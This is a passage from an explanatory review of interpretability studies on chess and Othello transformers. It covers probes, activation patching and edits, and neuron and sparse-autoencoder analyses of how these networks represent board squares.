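Litman then tested which part of the fork mattered. When the enemy queen was removed, so that the knight only gave check, about 70% of the moves still reached a high score at the same point. When the king was moved away instead, so that the knight only attacked the queen, 32% did. Removing one attention head from that layer stopped the fork from being the preferred move on 62 of 100 boards, while removing any other head did so on at most 11.

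The head looked like a fork detector, but all the tested moves were knight moves. The next post, *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3*, reinterprets the head as mainly suppressing pointless knight moves. A similar mistake is possible with Leela's piece-movement heads, because an ablation can show that a head matters for a tactic even when its role is broader.

Which layers perform a computation can also depend on the input. Maia-3 takes the players' ratings as input and imitates play at that level. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised this rating from 700 to 2500 without changing any weights. The average depth of the heads that affect a knight fork increased by 0.88 layers, compared with 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by other pieces. A finding about which layers put a fact into a token may therefore hold only for the skill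 level tested.

In another informal forum experiment, on a different chess transformer, dividing the king's token by ten just before the output layer usually reduced the probability of a king move from over 10% to under 1%. Castling was an exception, perhaps because the rook's token also supports it. The result is weak evidence about how the network stores information, since the output layer reads the edited token directly. A more informative test would shrink the token in an earlier layer and compare the effect with that of shrinking another piece's token.

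### When the placebo works better

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows that even a careful probe and a large patching effect can lead to overstated conclusions. It studies a 270-million-parameter transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play chess without search. According to Monroe and colleagues, the model has 77 tokens, with one for each of the 64 squares and 13 for other information, such as castling rights.

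The pin study concerns absolute pins, in which a piece can't legally move because it would expose its own king. Its probe detects these pins well. However, patching the pin direction changes the network's predictions of the player's prospects less than patching a placebo direction, which represents the alignment of a king with a piece that moves along lines. The two directions are nearly at right angles, and the study patched both at the same strength, so the pin direction's effect is not good evidence that the network uses pins in particular.

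The network sorts its predictions into ranges of value, and the patch often moved a prediction into a different range. But in a second control, which scored each available move separately, the recommended move rarely changed. Reporting only the changes in range would have greatly overstated the patch's effect on play.

The concern about placebo directions doesn't directly apply to the Leela result, because Jenner and colleagues replaced whole tokens and didn't choose a direction. As a control, they patched other squares, which supports the claim that h4's token is unusually important. It doesn't show that the token matters because it represents the rook's move, since the corruption may change several facts about h4 at once, including which pieces could defend it. Testing corrupted boards that change which pieces can defend h4 but leave the checkmate intact could help separate these explanations.

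The control on recommended moves also matters, because a move's log odds can fall without changing which move Leela chooses. A drop of 1.88 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%, but from 90% to only 58%, which would still make it the top move. It would help to know how often replacing h4's token changes Leela's top move.

The pin study also found that its probe worked best in one layer and its patches in another. The gap is smaller in Leela, where the probe for the follow-up is most accurate after layer 12, but the follow-up's destination matters most around layers 10 and 11. By then, L12H12 may have passed the information on to the first move's destination. The residual connection would preserve a readable copy at h4, but the network would no longer need it.

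A pin involves the pinned piece, its king and the attacker, so the network could store information about the pin in any of their tokens or in all three. Training the probe on one token at a time would show which tokens contain this information, and patching the pin direction at one token at a time would show whether the network uses it there.

### Where do facts about the whole board go?

In image transformers, some patch tokens lose the information about their own patch and hold information about the whole image instead. None of these chess studies reports a square token that does the same. The closest finding is the pair of value features in BT4's last layer, which are active on every square when the player is clearly winning or losing. The network copies this information to all 64 tokens, so no single token has to lose its own square's information to store it.

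Designers also include some global information in every token's input. In Maia-3, each square's input contains 96 numbers for the pieces on that square, now and earlier, and 256 for the two players' ratings. Nearly three quarters of the input to e4's token therefore describes the players rather than e4. The token can still be spatially aligned, because the ratings are the same for every square and the other 96 numbers are specific to e4.

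The geometric bias depends on a summary of the whole board, so information such as the stage of the game can also affect every square without any particular token having to store it. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied has a similar mechanism, called smolgen.

A few features of these networks could still lead them to store unrelated information in a square's token. In Jenner and colleagues' network, the value head reduces each token to 32 numbers and joins them into a list of 2,048. It can apply different weights to different squares, so it could learn to read a fact about the whole board from one corner square. Chessformer's value head averages the tokens, so it can't weight squares differently. On a given board, some squares are also nearly useless to the policy head because no legal move starts or ends there. In the last layers, their tokens could hold other information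 with little harm to the policy head's output.

Unusually long vectors are the usual sign of reuse in image transformers, but length would be a poor guide in this Leela network, which keeps its tokens at similar lengths by normalising the residual stream itself. A better method would be to train two probes on single tokens, one for what stands on the token's square and one for who is winning. A token would count as reused if the first probe failed on it and the second did better on it than on other tokens. In Ruoss and colleagues' network, one could also run the second probe on the 13 extra tokens. If they hold most of the information about who is winning, they may already serve the same purpose as registers in image transformers.

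## Do neurons line up with squares when the network is not shaped like a board?

OthelloGPT reads a game of Othello as a list of moves, so its tokens stand for moves rather than squares. If it still represents every square, a board-shaped layout can't be the reason, so it helps show what a network can learn from the game alone.

### Training on lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built OthelloGPT to test whether a network trained only on sequences would learn to represent the process that produced them. The network has eight layers and represents each token as a vector of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). The tokens' vectors are random when training begins, so nothing in the input marks C4 and C5 as neighbours.

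The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a copy on data with no games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The copy's error rate was 0.02%.

Predicting legal moves is difficult without seeing the board. A player must place a disc so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's discs. The enclosed discs then change colour, which can happen to the same disc many times during a game. The list of moves shows which squares are full, but the network has to compute each disc's current colour.

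### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Li and colleagues trained probes on the latest move's token to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer, were wrong only 1.7% of the time in the network's best layer, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

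A nonlinear probe might compute the board itself rather than read it from the model, a doubt that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises about this study. The same probes were wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained network, so they can't compute the board from just any activations. But training could still have produced useful features that the probe then combined into the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by relabelling each disc as "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move or "yours" if it belongs to the opponent.

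| Method | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess each square's usual contents at that point in the game | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The labels matter so much because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then m × t, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, whereas a nonlinear probe can do both. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes may therefore have found the colour by combining m and t, which the network had already computed.

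The linear probes' scores on black and white fit this explanation. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be right 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time, close to the 79.6% and 75.0% that the two studies found. Empty squares are easy to identify even in an untrained network, so identifying who owns each disc is a better test of whether training has produced a representation of the board.

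AlphaZero's designers built the same point of view into its input, which separates the mover's pieces from the opponent's. OthelloGPT acquired it in training.

The result holds across several model designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves, including versions of T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They matched the models' features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the features were very similar across models.

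### A direction for each square

A linear probe for one square has three lists of 512 weights, one each for "mine", "yours" and "empty". Each list defines a direction in the space of activations, so 64 squares give 192 directions. All 192 apply to the same vector. The vector at the token for a move to C4 contains the state of the whole board after that move, not just of C4.

The probe's answer depends only on the differences between a square's three directions, so two directions are enough to describe the square. Singh and colleagues used this to test whether the network stores a square's contents more than once. After layer 5 in their numbering, a probe read the squares with 99.4% accuracy. When they removed a square's two directions from the activations and trained a new probe, its accuracy was 33%, no better than chance. The network therefore has no second linear copy of the square's contents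 at that layer, although it could have a nonlinear one.

Each of these directions generally involves many of the 512 numbers, since the residual stream has no privileged basis that would align it with a single coordinate. A researcher has to train a probe to find where OthelloGPT represents a square, whereas in AlphaZero they can start looking for information about e4 at e4's position.

Editing the activations shows that the network uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues changed the contents of a square by adding the matching direction to the latest token's vector, the same kind of edit that redirected the player in Sokoban. They then took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Li and colleagues had earlier made similar edits by repeatedly adjusting the activations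 until a nonlinear probe produced the desired output. Each row of the table below averages 1,000 cases.

| Edit | Errors without edit | Errors after edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner, nonlinear probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner, adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc, adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

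These results are strong evidence even without a comparison against random directions, because random damage would be unlikely to produce exactly the right set of legal moves. The unreachable boards also rule out that the network merely recalls similar games. In the Sokoban experiments, the location of an edit determined which square it affected, whereas in OthelloGPT every edit goes to the same token and only its direction determines the square.

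Nanda and colleagues also traced how the network identifies empty squares. Attention in the first layer copies information about earlier moves into the latest token. A probe distinguishes empty from full squares with 76.8% accuracy before this step and 98.9% after it. The vector that attention writes for a move points almost opposite to the "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862. Each playable square has a learned vector at the input and a score at the output, but the layers in between have no position assigned to it.

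### Similar directions for neighbouring squares

The directions still reflect the shape of the board. When Li and colleagues reduced their probes' weights to a few dimensions and connected neighbouring squares, the result looked somewhat like a board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* repeated this with Nanda and colleagues' linear probes and found a clearer grid, whose rows and columns were roughly straight.

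Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, measured this resemblance. Instead of learning 192 separate directions, their probe learns a vector r_s for each square and a vector f_c for each of the three possible contents. It scores content c on square s as

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

The matrix B is a linear function of the network's activations. With 52 numbers per square and two per content, the probe reaches 99% accuracy using 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for ordinary linear probes.

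About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belong to squares that touch that square on the board. This could be just because neighbouring squares often have related contents. To check, Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, which represented the same boards using a random vector for each combination of square and content. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were for OthelloGPT's activations, compared with 24% for the artificial ones.

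So a network without a grid can still learn some of the board's geometry, in the form of similarity between directions. It's less clear whether OthelloGPT uses this similarity. Edits based on the new probe left almost no errors, but so did edits based on ordinary linear probes. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network combines square and content vectors in this way.

### Neurons that detect patterns

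Each layer of OthelloGPT also has a small network with 2,048 hidden neurons. These neurons form a privileged basis, so each one is more likely to have a readable meaning than a single dimension of the residual stream.

According to an earlier analysis, which Singh and colleagues extend, OthelloGPT probably relies on a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules about small parts of the board. Neuron 421 in layer 1 follows one such rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule can be wrong because it doesn't depend on who owned the discs on B4 and C4, but later layers can correct the mistake.

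Other neurons detect patterns that make a move legal. Such a pattern consists of an empty square, a line of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own discs at the far end. There are 1,036 of these patterns across all starting squares, directions and lengths, with 15 to 18 for each square outside the centre. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 that were tied to a single move detected 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) The analysis couldn't rule out that the network also uses a more general algorithm.

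Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The tree receives 320 yes-or-no facts: whether each square is mine, theirs or empty, which square the last player chose, and which discs that move flipped. It checks up to four of these facts, each chosen based on the previous results, and then predicts the neuron's activation. Each path to a high prediction becomes a rule, such as "C0 is empty and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". If a tree gives several rules, the neuron is active when any of them holds.

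In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). They also did better than sparse linear models, which add up a few facts with different weights. Such a sum can rise when only some of the conditions hold, while a tree can require all of them together. The trees' better performance therefore suggests that many neurons respond to combinations of squares, which AlphaZero's covariance maps couldn't establish.

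The remaining neurons may not be rule-based, or their rules may be too long for a tree with four questions. The longest pattern that makes a move legal spans eight squares.

To test the rules, Singh and colleagues chose two three-square patterns for each playable square, one on a diagonal and one on a row or column. They then zeroed the neurons whose rules matched one of the patterns. If the rules are right, the move's probability should fall more when that pattern makes the move legal than when the other pattern does.

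| Effect on the move's probability | Matching pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall, in percentage points | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% of cases |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |

The fall is larger for the matching pattern on every measure, by a factor of about two to four. Leaving out the middle 4×4 squares raises this factor to ten on the strictest measure, but Singh and colleagues chose to do so after seeing weak results near the centre. The fall for the other pattern may mean that some of the neurons support a move to that square in several ways. The network's predictions remained 99.4% accurate after the ablation, so it must have other ways to recognise these moves.

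In the earlier analysis, removing pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move they detect by an average of 1.5%, while the probabilities of other moves changed by 0.03%. These neurons line up with squares in the sense that each supports a move to a particular square. But a neuron's index doesn't identify that square, and the pattern the neuron detects covers several other squares.

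### Can a sparse feature stand for one square?

A sparse autoencoder could in principle find a separate feature for each of the 192 square states, such as "C4 is mine". An early search of OthelloGPT found accurate features for only 33 of them, by one count. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* that expecting one feature per square state was too strict, because a feature might represent a common arrangement of pieces instead of a single square.

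They trained more than 500 autoencoders each for OthelloGPT and a chess model of the same design, which had been trained on 16 million human games written as text. They scored the autoencoders in two ways. *Coverage* is the F1 score of the single feature that best detects each square state, averaged over all the states. *Board reconstruction* uses every feature that is at least 95% precise for some square state, and counts a piece as present if any of its features is active.

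For example, suppose one feature detects a knight on f3 in half of the boards that have one, and another detects it in the other half, both without false alarms. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. Coverage for that square state is therefore 0.67, but reconstruction is perfect because the two features together detect every knight on f3.

| Score | Autoencoder, untrained network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
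|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The scores leave out empty squares, so they cover 128 of Othello's 192 square states. The large gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that many features detect a piece on a square only in certain circumstances. For example, when one chess feature is active at all, there's a 98% chance of a white knight on f3. When its activation is more than half its maximum, there's also a 98% chance of a black bishop on g4.

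The linear probes score almost perfectly, so the activations must contain more information about the board than the autoencoders recover. The low coverage is therefore partly a limitation of the autoencoders and doesn't prove that the network stores squares only in combination. In a later comparison, OthelloGPT's raw hidden neurons reconstructed the board surprisingly well, though less accurately than the autoencoder features.

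For chess, a high reconstruction score could also come from guessing the stage of the game. Most pieces start on known squares, so the number of moves played reveals a lot about the early board. When Karvonen and colleagues counted pieces on their starting squares, features from the first layer scored 0.52. Without those pieces, the score fell to 0.01, so they excluded them from their main results.

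### Editing a chess board that exists only as directions

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) compared probes and autoencoders as tools for editing. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million online games, with each move written as a starting and a destination square, such as e2e4. They then used linear probes to predict which of the twelve kinds of piece, if any, stood on each square.

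Edits along the linear probes' directions succeeded 88% of the time, measured by the probability the model gave to moves that were legal on the edited board. Edits based on the autoencoders succeeded 41% of the time. Probes were most accurate in later layers, while edits worked best in earlier ones, perhaps because the network had already used the information by the later layers.

Davis and colleagues also found that the direction for a particular piece is roughly the sum of a direction for its type and a direction for its colour. For example, the direction for a white knight on f3 is close to the sum of the directions for "knight on f3" and "white piece on f3". Lee and colleagues' Othello probe also splits the state of a square into simpler parts.

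Davis and colleagues found that their model's activations depend mainly on the current board, although a list-based model might represent the same board differently depending on the order of moves that led to it. The same edit can therefore work at different points in a game. This makes the directions more like a stable map of the board, even though the tokens they come from have no fixed squares.

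It is harder to explain how these models turn a list of moves into a board. In chess, a move can empty one square, fill another and remove an opposing piece, so the method OthelloGPT uses for empty squares wouldn't be enough. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm to explain how a transformer trained on written chess games does this.

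### What changes without a grid

OthelloGPT and the chess language models show that a network can represent every square without board-shaped activations. A convolutional network or a transformer with a token for each square has a particular position for C4 before training begins. OthelloGPT has no such position, so training can place its directions for C4 almost anywhere in the 512-dimensional space, and they may differ between training runs.

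The grid also affects whether a network can reuse the same feature or pattern detector across squares. In Leela's transformer, a single sparse feature marks the player's pawns on all 64 squares, because the network applies the same weights to every square token. OthelloGPT applies the same weights to every move token instead, so it needs different directions and pattern detectors for different squares. A convolutional network could learn one filter for a short diagonal pattern and use it across the board.

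These differences follow from the architectures, but others may come from training. OthelloGPT learned to predict every legal move in random games, while AlphaZero learned to choose strong moves. AlphaZero also receives the board as input, so its early layers don't have to reconstruct it. Results can differ even with the same architecture. Li and colleagues trained another OthelloGPT on part of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, and their best nonlinear probes were wrong 9.4% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the version trained on random games. The championship version had less data and a different kind of data, so either could explain the gap.

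Comparisons of single neurons have the same problem. Singh and colleagues' trees describe almost half the hidden neurons in one layer of OthelloGPT, whereas chess players found the hidden neurons of Leela's transformer hard to interpret. This difference doesn't show that removing the grid makes neurons more readable, because the studies measured readability differently. OthelloGPT also has about 25 million parameters for a fairly simple task, which may be enough for many patterns to have their own neurons.

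Othello allows a cleaner experiment. Players fill each square only once, so one could give a transformer 64 square tokens and mark each with the number of the move that filled it. This input contains the same information as a list of moves, and the network would still have to compute which player owns each disc. One could train this transformer and an ordinary OthelloGPT of the same size to predict legal moves in the same games, then fit decision trees to the hidden neurons of both. If the trees explained a similar share of neurons in each, the grid would affect where the network stores information, but not how readable its neurons are.
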